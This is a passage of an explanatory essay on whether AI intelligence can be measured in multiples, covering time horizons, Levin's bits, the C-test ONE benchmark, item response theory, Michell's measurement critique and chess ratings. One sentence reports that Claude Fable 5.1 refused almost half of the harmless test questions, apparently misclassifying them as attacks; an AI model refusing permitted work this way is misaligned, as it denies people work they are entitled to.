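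Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the same multiple always represents the same improvement. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI by looking at which of 26 systems had solved it, then compared that difficulty with the time humans needed. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was in this flat range, so some of the 600-fold increase since then was comparatively easy to achieve.

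Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability from its successes, without using horizons. When converted to the same units, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. That supports METR's trend, but we still can't calculate how many times more able one system is than another, because the ability scale has no natural zero.

All of this applies to software tasks that a program can mark. METR expects horizons for other valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results from two of the new tasks that require judgment: METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations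 of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. An AI could therefore be hundreds of times better than GPT-4 at self-contained programming but have a much smaller advantage at choosing what to program.

### Legg, Hutter and Hibbard

Human working time measures how hard a task is for humans. A person takes longer to multiply two 20-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a crowd, but for a computer the multiplication is far easier. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define difficulty without referring to people.

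Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known one in 2007 and called it universal intelligence. An agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards, which add up to at most 1. Its intelligence is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more:

intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward,

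where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The result is zero for an agent that never earns anything, so division seems allowed.

However, the ratios would be strange, because each additional bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 5 and 25 bits. A gets full marks in both, while B gets full marks in the simpler one and zero in the other. A would be only about one part in a million more intelligent than B, even though it can do something B can't do at all. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an odd enough language can give almost any agent a score close to the maximum or the minimum.

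Bill Hibbard objected in 2011 that easy environments count for too much in this formula, and proposed counting levels instead. In his version, the agent plays a game against another program. In each round both choose 0 or 1, and the agent wins if the choices match. An agent defeats an opponent if it eventually learns to win every round. Opponents on higher levels may use more computing time per move, which lets them behave in more complex ways. The agent's intelligence is the highest level for which it can defeat every opponent on that level and all lower ones.

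Hibbard's measure rewards an agent for solving harder problems, but its levels, like Alexander's infinite ordinals, only give an order. An agent on level 4 seems twice as intelligent as one on level 2, but if Hibbard had inserted another level between the second and the third, the same agents would be on levels 5 and 2, and the ratio would be 2.5.

### Levin's bits

Leonid Levin's work from the 1970s leads to a measure with a more natural unit. Suppose we want a program that produces a certain answer, and we can check the answer but have no idea how to write the program. We could run all possible programs side by side and give shorter ones more time. There are 2^L possible strings of L bits, so a program of that length gets about 1/2^L of the total. If it needs T steps to produce the answer, the whole search takes about

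2^L × T steps.

The base-2 logarithm of this number is the difficulty in bits, which Levin's followers write as Kt:

Kt = L + log₂(T).

If several programs would work, we use the one with the lowest total. Making a program one bit shorter lowers the total as much as halving its running time. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 20 + 10 = 30 bits, and so does a 10-bit program that runs for about a million steps. In either case, the search takes about a billion steps.

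Kt has a sensible zero, since at zero bits there is nothing to search for. Its unit means the same at every level, because one more bit always doubles the search. Unlike the number of candidates who fail, Kt can be estimated for a problem that nobody has solved, as long as the examiner built the problem from a known solution.

### C-test ONE

Hernández-Orallo used Kt to build C-test ONE, a test for AI that came out in October 2026. Each question is the beginning of a sequence, and the AI has to give the next five terms. For example, "H, H, L, B, B, C" continues with "N, O, F, N, N" because the terms are the first letters of the chemical elements in order.

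Sequences often have more than one reasonable continuation. After "a, b, b, c, c", the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Hernández-Orallo kept a sequence only if no rival rule was about as simple as the intended one. An AI model wrote 151 sequences. Of these, 107 were valid, 71 had a single reasonable continuation and 51 passed the last check, which required a small language model to continue the sequence correctly, with a hint if necessary.

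The small model, Qwen3-14B, also determines how difficult each question is. Hernández-Orallo used hints in English instead of programs in a computer language. A hint's length in bits depends on how probable the model rates its words, given the sequence, so "chemical elements" takes few bits after a list of their initials. The difficulty is the length of the shortest hint that works, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to reach the answer. Some sequences needed no hint and had a difficulty of only about eight bits, all from the number of tokens, while the hardest had a difficulty of 380 bits.

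Twelve other AI models then took the test. Across these models, the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so questions with more bits were harder. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to 50%, just as its time horizon is the task length at which that happens. These abilities had a correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks.

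It is less clear that the correlation with success depends on Levin's formula. Leaving out running time changed it only from −0.79 to −0.78. Counting the letters in a short description of the rule gave −0.70, so much of the correlation arises because complicated rules take longer to describe. But the letter count did much worse when other small models set the difficulty. Some failures were also unrelated to difficulty. Claude Fable 5.1 refused almost half of the time, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the odd sequences as attacks, so Hernández-Orallo used a version in which another model takes over.

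### Checking for a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo describes the bits as a ratio scale and tests this by repeating the measurement with two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. If all three scales share a true zero, converting abilities from one scale to another should only require multiplying by a constant, as with kilometres and miles. Otherwise, it should also require adding a constant, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

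The results fit a fixed multiple. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and the shifts between scales were 7 bits or less, too small to distinguish from zero. The success curves imply the following abilities for two of the twelve models:

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, bits | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, bits | 87 | 121 | 78 |
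| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Difference, bits | 73 | 118 | 74 |
| Ratio of search effort | 10²² | 3 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10²² |

By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly twice as smart as Claude Haiku 4.5, whichever small model we use to set the scale. The difference in bits varies much more with that choice, and so does the ratio of search effort, which is two to the power of that difference.

This is the best evidence so far that an intelligence test can support multiplication, but it has gaps. The hardest question that Qwen3-8B could certify had 190 bits, so the 239 in the table is an extrapolation, as are the figures for about half of the twelve models on that scale. Two models with abilities near zero also help to fix the zero point. Without them, the shifts are still compatible with zero but much more uncertain.

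Even a perfect fit would not prove that the shared zero is the right one. If three people measured everyone's height from the top of the same table, one in centimetres, one in inches and one in hands, their results would be exactly proportional, but all three would get the ratios between heights wrong. The three small models are similar language models, and two belong to the same family, so they could easily share a wrong zero. The theory also allows for shifts, because switching from one programming language to another can change the length of the shortest program by up to a fixed number of bits. If a switch added 100 bits to everything, abilities of 200 and 100 would become 300 and 200, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5. Hernández-Orallo calls the comparison only an empirical check.

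### Twice as difficult, a million times the effort

Suppose a computer searches blindly and tries about a million steps a second:

| Difficulty | Time to search | Difficulty compared with 20 bits | Effort compared with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second | 1 | 1 |
| 21 bits | 2 seconds | 1.05 times | 2 times |
| 40 bits | 12 days | 2 times | a million times |
| 60 bits | 35,000 years | 3 times | a trillion times |

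If A can solve 40-bit problems in the time B takes to solve 20-bit ones, A is twice as smart measured by difficulty and about a million times as smart measured by effort. Both measures come from the same formula and have a true zero.

"1000x" can therefore describe a modest gain or an impossible one. An agent that searches 1,000 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol gains ten bits, going from 160 to 170, an improvement of 6%. An agent that can handle 1,000 times as many bits would have to solve 160,000-bit problems, and a blind search for the answer to one would take a number of steps with more than 48,000 digits.

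But GPT-5.6 Sol can't be searching blindly either, because at 160 bits that would take about 10⁴⁸ steps, far more than all the world's computers could carry out in the age of the universe. It must recognise patterns that greatly shorten the search, like a chess player who considers only three of the 30 legal moves. Kt is an upper limit on the effort a problem requires, and a clever agent may need only a tiny fraction of it. So the effort column applies to blind searchers, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for a real mind.

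### The logarithm of computing power

We can compare AI systems by their effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If A's training used three times as much computing power as B's, and A's methods need only a quarter as much for the same result, A has 12 times B's effective compute. This is an equivalent number, because B's developers would have needed 12 times as much computing power to match A with their own methods.

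Few people think that 12 times the effective compute makes a model 12 times as smart. In the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in computing power lowered a language model's loss by only about 11%. Some researchers and commentators conclude that intelligence grows with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount:

intelligence = c + k × log₁₀(effective compute).

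One proponent tried in 2026 to estimate k in IQ points. An AI's success rate on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. On a logarithmic scale, these curves are symmetrical and about equally wide, with scores on a typical benchmark rising from 10% to 90% with about ten times the effective compute. People's chance of answering a single IQ test question correctly follows the same kind of curve as IQ rises, typically going from 10% to 90% over about 50 points. Matching the widths of the curves gives about 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

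If that is right, 1,000 times the effective compute adds 150 points. An IQ of 1,000 would take 10¹⁸ times as much effective compute as an IQ of 100. The IQ of 10,000 that Masayoshi Son predicted in 2017 would take 10¹⁹⁸ times as much, a multiple far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Both IQs are beyond the human range, so these figures assume that the curves keep the same width there.

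### Objections to the logarithm

Critics replied that the shape of the curves reflects benchmarks more than intelligence. Benchmark developers don't publish tests that AI has already mastered, and they choose the difficulty so that a test stays useful for a while. Scores then have to level off as they approach 100%, so the curves might look the same however fast AI was improving. The proponent answered that this doesn't explain why the curves are symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale. That is a fair point, but it supports the logarithm as a convenient scale more than as a law of nature.

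The exchange rate of 50 points per tenfold increase in compute is less well supported. Maxim Lott's project TrackingAI gives AI models IQ questions that are not available online. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year over that period, by the proponent's own estimate, so scores seem to have risen 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase, which is below the bottom of the range. The proponent responds that AI's abilities are uneven and that it improves slowly on its weakest types of question. Another critic noted that smaller versions of leading models seem closer in intelligence to the larger ones than the formula implies. However, developers train the smaller versions on the outputs of larger models, which makes their training unusually efficient.

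The formula also has an odd implication for people. Almost everyone has an IQ between 55 and 145. At 50 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that range corresponds to a 63-fold difference, but one healthy adult brain is rarely twice the size of another. Either some brains use much better algorithms than others, or the 50-point figure for AI doesn't apply to people.

Effective compute is also hard to measure separately from performance, because researchers find out that one method is four times as efficient as another by comparing the methods' results.

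A recent change is hard to reconcile with a fixed exchange rate between effective compute and loss. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 to the newest, on the same set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. If every tenfold increase in effective compute lowered the loss by the same amount, and effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would now have to grow ten-million-fold a year. More likely, a tenfold increase now lowers the loss by more than it used to, or the newer models have trained on material that resembles OpenAI's code more closely.

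### "Plus k" and "times n"

If intelligence does grow with the logarithm of effective compute, "A is 50 points smarter than B" is a more natural comparison than "A is 1.5 times as smart as B." Ten times the effective compute takes a model from 100 to 150 or from 200 to 250, so the same increase in compute multiplies the score by 1.5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. The constant c in the formula is also arbitrary, and changing it would change these ratios but not the 50-point difference.

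The proponent of the 50-point estimate argues that the difference in IQ also determines who wins. If an agent with an IQ of 200 reliably outwits one with an IQ of 100, then one with an IQ of 1,000 should outwit one with an IQ of 900 just as reliably, even though the first ratio is 2 and the second is about 1.1. Nobody has observed either contest, but chess ratings work this way. A 200-point lead gives about the same chance of winning at any level.

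On this view, someone can still say that A has 1,000 times B's effective compute. But that multiple compares what went into the agents, and 1,000 times the input doesn't necessarily make A 1,000 times as smart.

Weather forecasting shows how a tenfold improvement can turn into a fixed gain. Small errors in today's measurements grow as the forecast looks further ahead. Suppose they double every day and a half, and the forecast is useless once they reach a certain size. A tenfold reduction in the initial error then buys log₂(10) = 3.3 doublings, or five more days:

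| Error in today's measurements | Useful forecast | Gain | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | | |
| 1/10 | 10 days | 5 days | 2 |
| 1/100 | 15 days | 5 days | 1.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 20 days | 5 days | 1.3 |

Days have a true zero, so we can correctly say that the second forecaster sees twice as far ahead as the first. But that ratio applies only to those two, whereas ten times the precision adds five days for any of the forecasters.

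Real weather forecasts would gain less from added precision than the table shows, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double within hours and spread to larger ones. Meteorologists generally think that no measurements, however precise, could extend detailed forecasts much beyond two weeks. Near that limit, even 1,000 times the precision would add hardly any days.

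## The case that intelligence has no multiples

We can say that one weather forecaster sees twice as far ahead as another because days have a true zero and a fixed length. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no such unit, and that human ability mostly lacks one too. If so, neither "n times smarter" nor "k points smarter" has an exact meaning.

A score in a maths test depends on how well someone answers that kind of question, and only partly on how good they are at maths. Lewis therefore separates the link between the score and the quantity it estimates from the link between that quantity and what we care about. If both links are positive but imprecise, the scores usually still rank people correctly, so a person with six right answers out of ten is probably better at maths than a person with four.

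If one person's score on a mathematics test is 1.5 times another's, how many times better they are at mathematics depends on how ability relates to the score. If ability is proportional to the score, the first person is 1.5 times as good. If it is proportional to the square of the score, the multiple is 2.25, and if to the square root, 1.22. The first person is ahead in all three cases, so we can't work out which multiple is right from knowing who is ahead.

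Sometimes both links are strong. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because "fast" means little more than covering a short distance in little time. But nobody can say how many times better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional footballer. He didn't run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard, yet he won far more than ten times as many major trophies as most professionals.

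Many mental measures are in the same position. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and trained memory athletes can manage hundreds, but few would call the athletes dozens of times smarter. A language model's loss at predicting text also has a fixed unit, but the same reduction in errors can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task. An autopilot that works 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. For an AI searching for scientific breakthroughs, going from a 0% to a 1% success rate would be the important step.

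### Item response theory

Researchers have a more sophisticated way to get from scores to ability. Item response theory, which modern IQ tests use, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, so that it can compare people who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Their method became the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its formula is

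expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so its predictions stay the same if ten is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to zero, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97. On that scale, GPT-5 is 1.46 or 1.35 times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at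 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a ratio of 1.15.

Epoch AI agrees that the absolute values are meaningless, but considers the scale linear, so that a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. That would make it an interval scale. Lewis objects that the size of each gap comes from the assumed curve. The table compares the S-shaped curve in the formula with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

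| Rise in score on one benchmark | Gain in capability, S-shaped curve | Gain in capability, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 23 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 15 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 7 |
| 95% to 98% | 1 | 3 |

The four gains are equal with the S-shaped curve, but with the straight line the first is nearly eight times as large as the last. Ho and colleagues tried both and found they fit the data equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. Lewis thinks this is a fairly small problem in practice, since the two curves are similar in the middle and most models score in the middle range on some benchmark. Changing the curve would alter the gaps between neighbouring models but not the overall trend.

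The assumption that all benchmarks have a curve of the same shape matters more. Suppose we replace every capability C with e^C and stretch each benchmark's curve to compensate. All the predicted scores stay the same, but models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 now have 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The two gaps between them were equal, and now the second is 2.7 times as large as the first. Some psychologists use Mokken models, which assume only that each curve rises and that no two curves cross. These models rank people without measuring the gaps between them.

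People's impressions don't confirm the gaps either. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many users found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that users noticed the later step less because many other models came out in between, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable.

### Steady or exponential progress

The choice of scale can also decide whether AI seems to improve steadily or ever faster. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale predicts time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), using the formula

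time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

| Step | Gain in capability | Gain in predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.37 | 11 minutes |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 0.37 | 135 minutes |

The two steps are equally large on one scale, and on the other the second is 12 times as large as the first.

Lewis thinks that treating ability as proportional to time horizon leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute increase is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so by this measure, one update would have improved AI more than all earlier research combined.

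Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs may rise exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and a less able person may need several times as long for everything. METR's own engineers completed some tasks about ten times faster than the people METR hired to do them for baseline timings. Part of this gap came from the engineers' familiarity with METR's code, from which the tasks were taken, but few people would call them ten times smarter even if they had been that much faster without it. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is a closer measure of ability than the horizon itself. The logarithm also rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and each additional six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

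A defender of time horizons can answer that time is what employers pay for, and that our impressions of ability may be logarithmic, like our impressions of loudness. Lewis accepts that this is possible, but points out that a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would then have become better by many orders of magnitude. An AI could also be 1,000 times better at mathematics than the average person without being better than a mathematician, so Alexandr Wang's "1000x" would no longer describe a superintelligence.

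### Whether abilities are quantities

The psychologist Joel Michell has criticised psychology on similar grounds since 1990. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, divides measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to show that an attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to find a way to estimate how much of it there is. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, so two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Military ranks have an order but don't add up, so a colonel's rank can't be a multiple of a captain's.

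In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) argues that psychologists have worked on the instrumental task for a century and assumed the result of the scientific one. They could do this partly because they adopted Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numbers to things according to rules, which makes every marked exam a measurement. *Thorndike's Credo* calls the underlying mistake the psychometrician's fallacy, the belief that "all ordered attributes are quantitative".

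Michell also blames the assumption that abilities are quantities on psychologists' wish to look scientific and their need for research grants. Even if that is right, the assumption could still be true, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. Michell's stronger point is that nobody has seriously tested the assumption.

It can be tested, even though nobody can lay two abilities end to end. Michell recommends a method called additive conjoint measurement, which requires only an order. Suppose that success depends on a person's ability plus the easiness of the question. Ann does better on question 2 than Ben does on question 1, and Ben does better on question 3 than Cat does on question 2:

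Ann + Q2 > Ben + Q1
Ben + Q3 > Cat + Q2.

If we add the two lines and remove what appears on both sides, we get

Ann + Q3 > Cat + Q1.

So Ann must do better on question 3 than Cat does on question 1. If she reliably does worse, adding a number for each person's ability to a number for each question's easiness cannot explain the results. A large set of results that passed every test of this kind would be good evidence for equal intervals, though not for a true zero. The method needs precise success rates, which are hard to get from people because they remember questions and get tired. Testers can reset an AI model and ask it the same question a thousand times, so the method should be much easier to use on AI.

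Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that Michell's arguments are largely irrelevant to item response theory. Its formula treats ability as a quantity, so researchers who check how well the formula fits the data are arguably testing that assumption too. Michell replies in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that the charge was against psychometricians, not their models. Michell (2008) adds that a good fit proves little, because test developers usually throw out questions that don't fit and, with enough effort, can find questions that fit almost any model.

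Michell also finds it odd that item response theory can estimate intervals only because people of the same ability sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same question. If every question had a sharp threshold, with everyone above it succeeding and everyone below it failing, the results would show only the order of people and questions. A person who passed ten questions would be better than one who passed nine, but by an unknown amount. If the randomness is just measurement error, it is strange that a more precise test would give less information about the intervals. It is less strange if the randomness is part of the ability itself, as it is for an archer whose arrows scatter around the target.

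### Choosing the tasks

Even if the ability to do each task were a quantity, somebody would have to decide which tasks count towards intelligence and how much. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains that this choice stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 difficult maths problems. If 60 of them depend on the same trick, an AI that learns the trick gains 20 percentage points at once, and a graph of its scores will appear to show a breakthrough.

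The choice can even reverse the order. The post mentions two versions of Google's Gemini 3, one of which solved about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest ones, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. Call them X and Y:

| Weight of the hardest problems | X's score | Y's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 54.5% | Y scores 1.4 times as much |
| 50% | 30% | 32.5% | Y scores 1.1 times as much |
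| 90% | 22% | 10.5% | X scores 2.1 times as much |

Combining many benchmarks does not necessarily solve the problem, because their developers tend to test the same things at the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Lewis points out that benchmark developers also published many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 on, and reasoning models are best at these skills. The newer tests also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older tests do. So part of the acceleration may come from the tests. The same may be true of METR's time horizons, since METR used different sets of tasks for short and long horizons. Lewis admits that a real acceleration would explain the data as well.

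Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further in *Extended Intelligence*, arguing that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, including tools, language and other people, much as a battery needs a wire and a socket to light a bulb. They conclude that different agents' intelligence can't be measured on one scale. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it preserved its reasoning, so surroundings clearly matter. But that is a better reason to compare A and B in the same surroundings, or at least to describe their surroundings, than to give up the comparison.

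### An election among environments

If any choice of tasks and weights is arbitrary, perhaps we should compare agents without adding up scores. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats the comparison as an election in which the voters are environments with rewards, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more in it, or for a tie. The size of the win doesn't count, because multiplying all the rewards in a game by 10,000 would leave it the same game.

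A simple majority vote could produce a cycle. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, shows that more complicated voting methods don't solve this problem. With a finite number of voters and at least three options, any method that ranks the options consistently and meets two modest conditions makes one voter a dictator, meaning that the ranking follows that voter's preferences whatever the others prefer. The conditions are that the method respects unanimous preferences and that its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what voters think of a third.

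A dictator here would be a single environment that decides who is smarter. Alexander shows that this is unacceptable because, for every agent, there is another that earns the same reward in that environment by repeating the first agent's moves without looking at anything.

Having infinitely many environments makes it possible to avoid this problem. Alexander assumes a fixed list of winning blocs, which are sets of environments whose votes decide the election. Of any set and its complement, exactly one is a winning bloc. Any set that contains a winning bloc is also one, and so is the overlap of any two winning blocs. These rules prevent circles. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share. Those shared environments form a winning bloc, so A beats C overall.

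The method puts all agents in a consistent order, with ties, but it gives no number, so it can't show whether A is slightly smarter than B or a thousand times smarter. The order also depends on which blocs are chosen as winning. When A does better in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, A wins if the even numbers are a winning bloc, and otherwise B wins. The method also ranks teams strangely, since a translator and a mathematician who always let the better one handle the job would together rank level with one of them. Nobody could use the method in practice, because mathematicians can prove that suitable lists of winning blocs exist but can't write one down.

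### Chess ratings

Games offer the best counterexample to the sceptics. In the Bradley-Terry model, every player has a strength s, and

chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A's odds of beating B are therefore s_A to s_B. A player with zero strength loses to everyone else, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. The multiples are also consistent. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, then A's odds against C are 6 to 1.

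Chess players know the logarithm of this strength as the Elo rating. The rating has no true zero, but differences in rating translate into odds:

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A player rated 2,800 has twice the rating of one rated 1,400, but about 3,200 times the strength. "A thousand times stronger at chess" means exactly a lead of 1,200 points. Game results can also show that the assumed curve is wrong. According to a footnote in *General capability*, chess ratings originally used a normal curve, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than it predicted, so it was replaced with the present curve.

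It is still not obvious that strength, rather than rating, is the right measure of chess ability. Suppose a median player is rated 1,000 points above a very weak one, and the world's best player is rated 1,850 points above the median player. The median player's odds of beating the weak one are about 300 to 1, and the best player's odds of beating the median player are about 42,000 to 1. The second gap is therefore more than 130 times as large as the first by odds, but less than twice as large by rating. "Less than twice" seems more natural, because a player who had 300 to 1 odds against the median player would lose at the same odds to someone already better than the world's best.

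The multiple also depends on what counts as one contest. Suppose A beats B in 60% of games, which makes A 1.5 times as strong. If they play best-of-11 matches, A wins 75% of them and is three times as strong. If they play best-of-101 matches, A wins 98% and is about 50 times as strong, although neither player has improved. For the same reason, the better side wins more reliably in tennis than in football or poker.

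Another problem is that players cannot become stronger once they play perfectly. Two perfect players at noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. The best chess engines may be approaching this point. They draw against each other so often that tournaments start them from positions that favour one side. They never lose to people, so by wins and losses they are infinitely stronger. Lewis doubts that they are infinitely better at chess, since much of their success comes from avoiding the mistakes that people make.

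When many games are drawn, the multiple depends on how we count the draws. If A wins one game in 100 against B and draws the other 99, A scores 50.5 points to B's 49.5 and is 1.02 times as strong. If we ignore the draws, A has won the only remaining game and is infinitely stronger.

A single strength rating also fails if the results don't rank the players in one consistent order. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) asks whether a system is good at chess if it can defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent such a player, because under that model anyone who usually beats the champion should beat the amateur even more reliably.

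Most intellectual work has no opponent, but we could treat each test question as one and count a right answer as a win. Someone who gets six out of ten right then has odds of 1.5 to 1, and someone who gets four right has odds of 0.67 to 1, a ratio of 2.25. Item response theory works in much the same way. If every question had the same slope, a given gain in ability would multiply the odds by the same factor on every question, and that factor would be a real multiple, as it is for a chess player's strength. But real benchmarks have different slopes. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds by 2.2 on one benchmark, WeirdML, and by about 8 on another, ARC-AGI.

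Even if developers built a test with equal slopes, it would give multiples only for answering questions like those in the test. That is enough for chess, because being good at chess means little more than winning at it. But for mathematics or intelligence, Lewis's second link would still be missing. Likewise, if the bits in C-test ONE do form a ratio scale, that scale measures only how hard a sequence an AI can continue.

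### Strength, correlation and temperature

Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends intelligence as a concept by comparing it with physical strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would do better at lifting weights, boxing, gripping and other such tasks. A single word for these abilities is useful because they tend to go together. Intelligence is about as good a concept as strength by that standard, since the correlation between people's verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, is 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strength of their two hands is 0.76.

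This is a good answer to the claim that "smarter" means nothing. But Alexander also says that there may be no objective answer to whether Tyson or Arnold Schwarzenegger is stronger, and a multiple requires more than a ranking. We can give rough multiples for strength because many tests of it measure force. If A lifts four times as much as B and grips three times as hard, "three or four times as strong" is a fair summary. Tests of intelligence have no shared unit like the newton, so it is much harder to say whether their multiples agree.

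Defenders of a single scale also point to correlations. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the Epoch Capabilities Index correlates with time horizons. Lewis accepts that these correlations justify talking about general ability. But even a very high correlation is weak evidence about multiples. The numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their own squares, even though doubling a number quadruples its square. Lewis found the same correlation, 0.97, between models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and their ranks.

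Lewis thinks we can often tell which of two gaps is larger, as well as which things rank higher. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is obviously much larger, even though nobody can say how many times as democratic one country is as another. In the same way, "vastly smarter" can be true even when "1,000 times smarter" has no exact meaning. For practical purposes, Lewis would replace questions about general capability with specific ones, such as how much damage AI-assisted hackers do or how much people pay for a better model.

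The most hopeful reply comes from the history of temperature. People could tell hot from cold long before they had a scale, and their first thermometers gave different readings. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, and their irregularities differ, so mercury and alcohol thermometers that match at two temperatures will give different readings in between. Lewis cites Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* on how scientists gradually improved their instruments and theories together.

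In the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition of temperature that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. An ideal heat engine running between boiling and freezing water takes in 373 joules of heat on the hot side for every 273 it gives off on the cold side, whatever it is made of. Thomson defined the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of these amounts of heat, which is 1.37. Before this theory, a sceptic could have wrongly argued that "1.37 times as hot" was meaningless.

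Intelligence might turn out the same way, and AI could help, since researchers can copy, reset and take apart a model but not a person. Lewis wonders whether effective compute might be a first hint of something like Thomson's engine. But early thermometers disagreed only slightly with one another, whereas the same progress in AI looks steady on one measure and exponential on another. Scientists could also check thermometers against water, which freezes and boils at nearly the same temperatures every time. AI benchmarks have no such fixed points, and developers keep replacing the benchmarks as models improve.

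## Whether more minds or more time can replace a better mind

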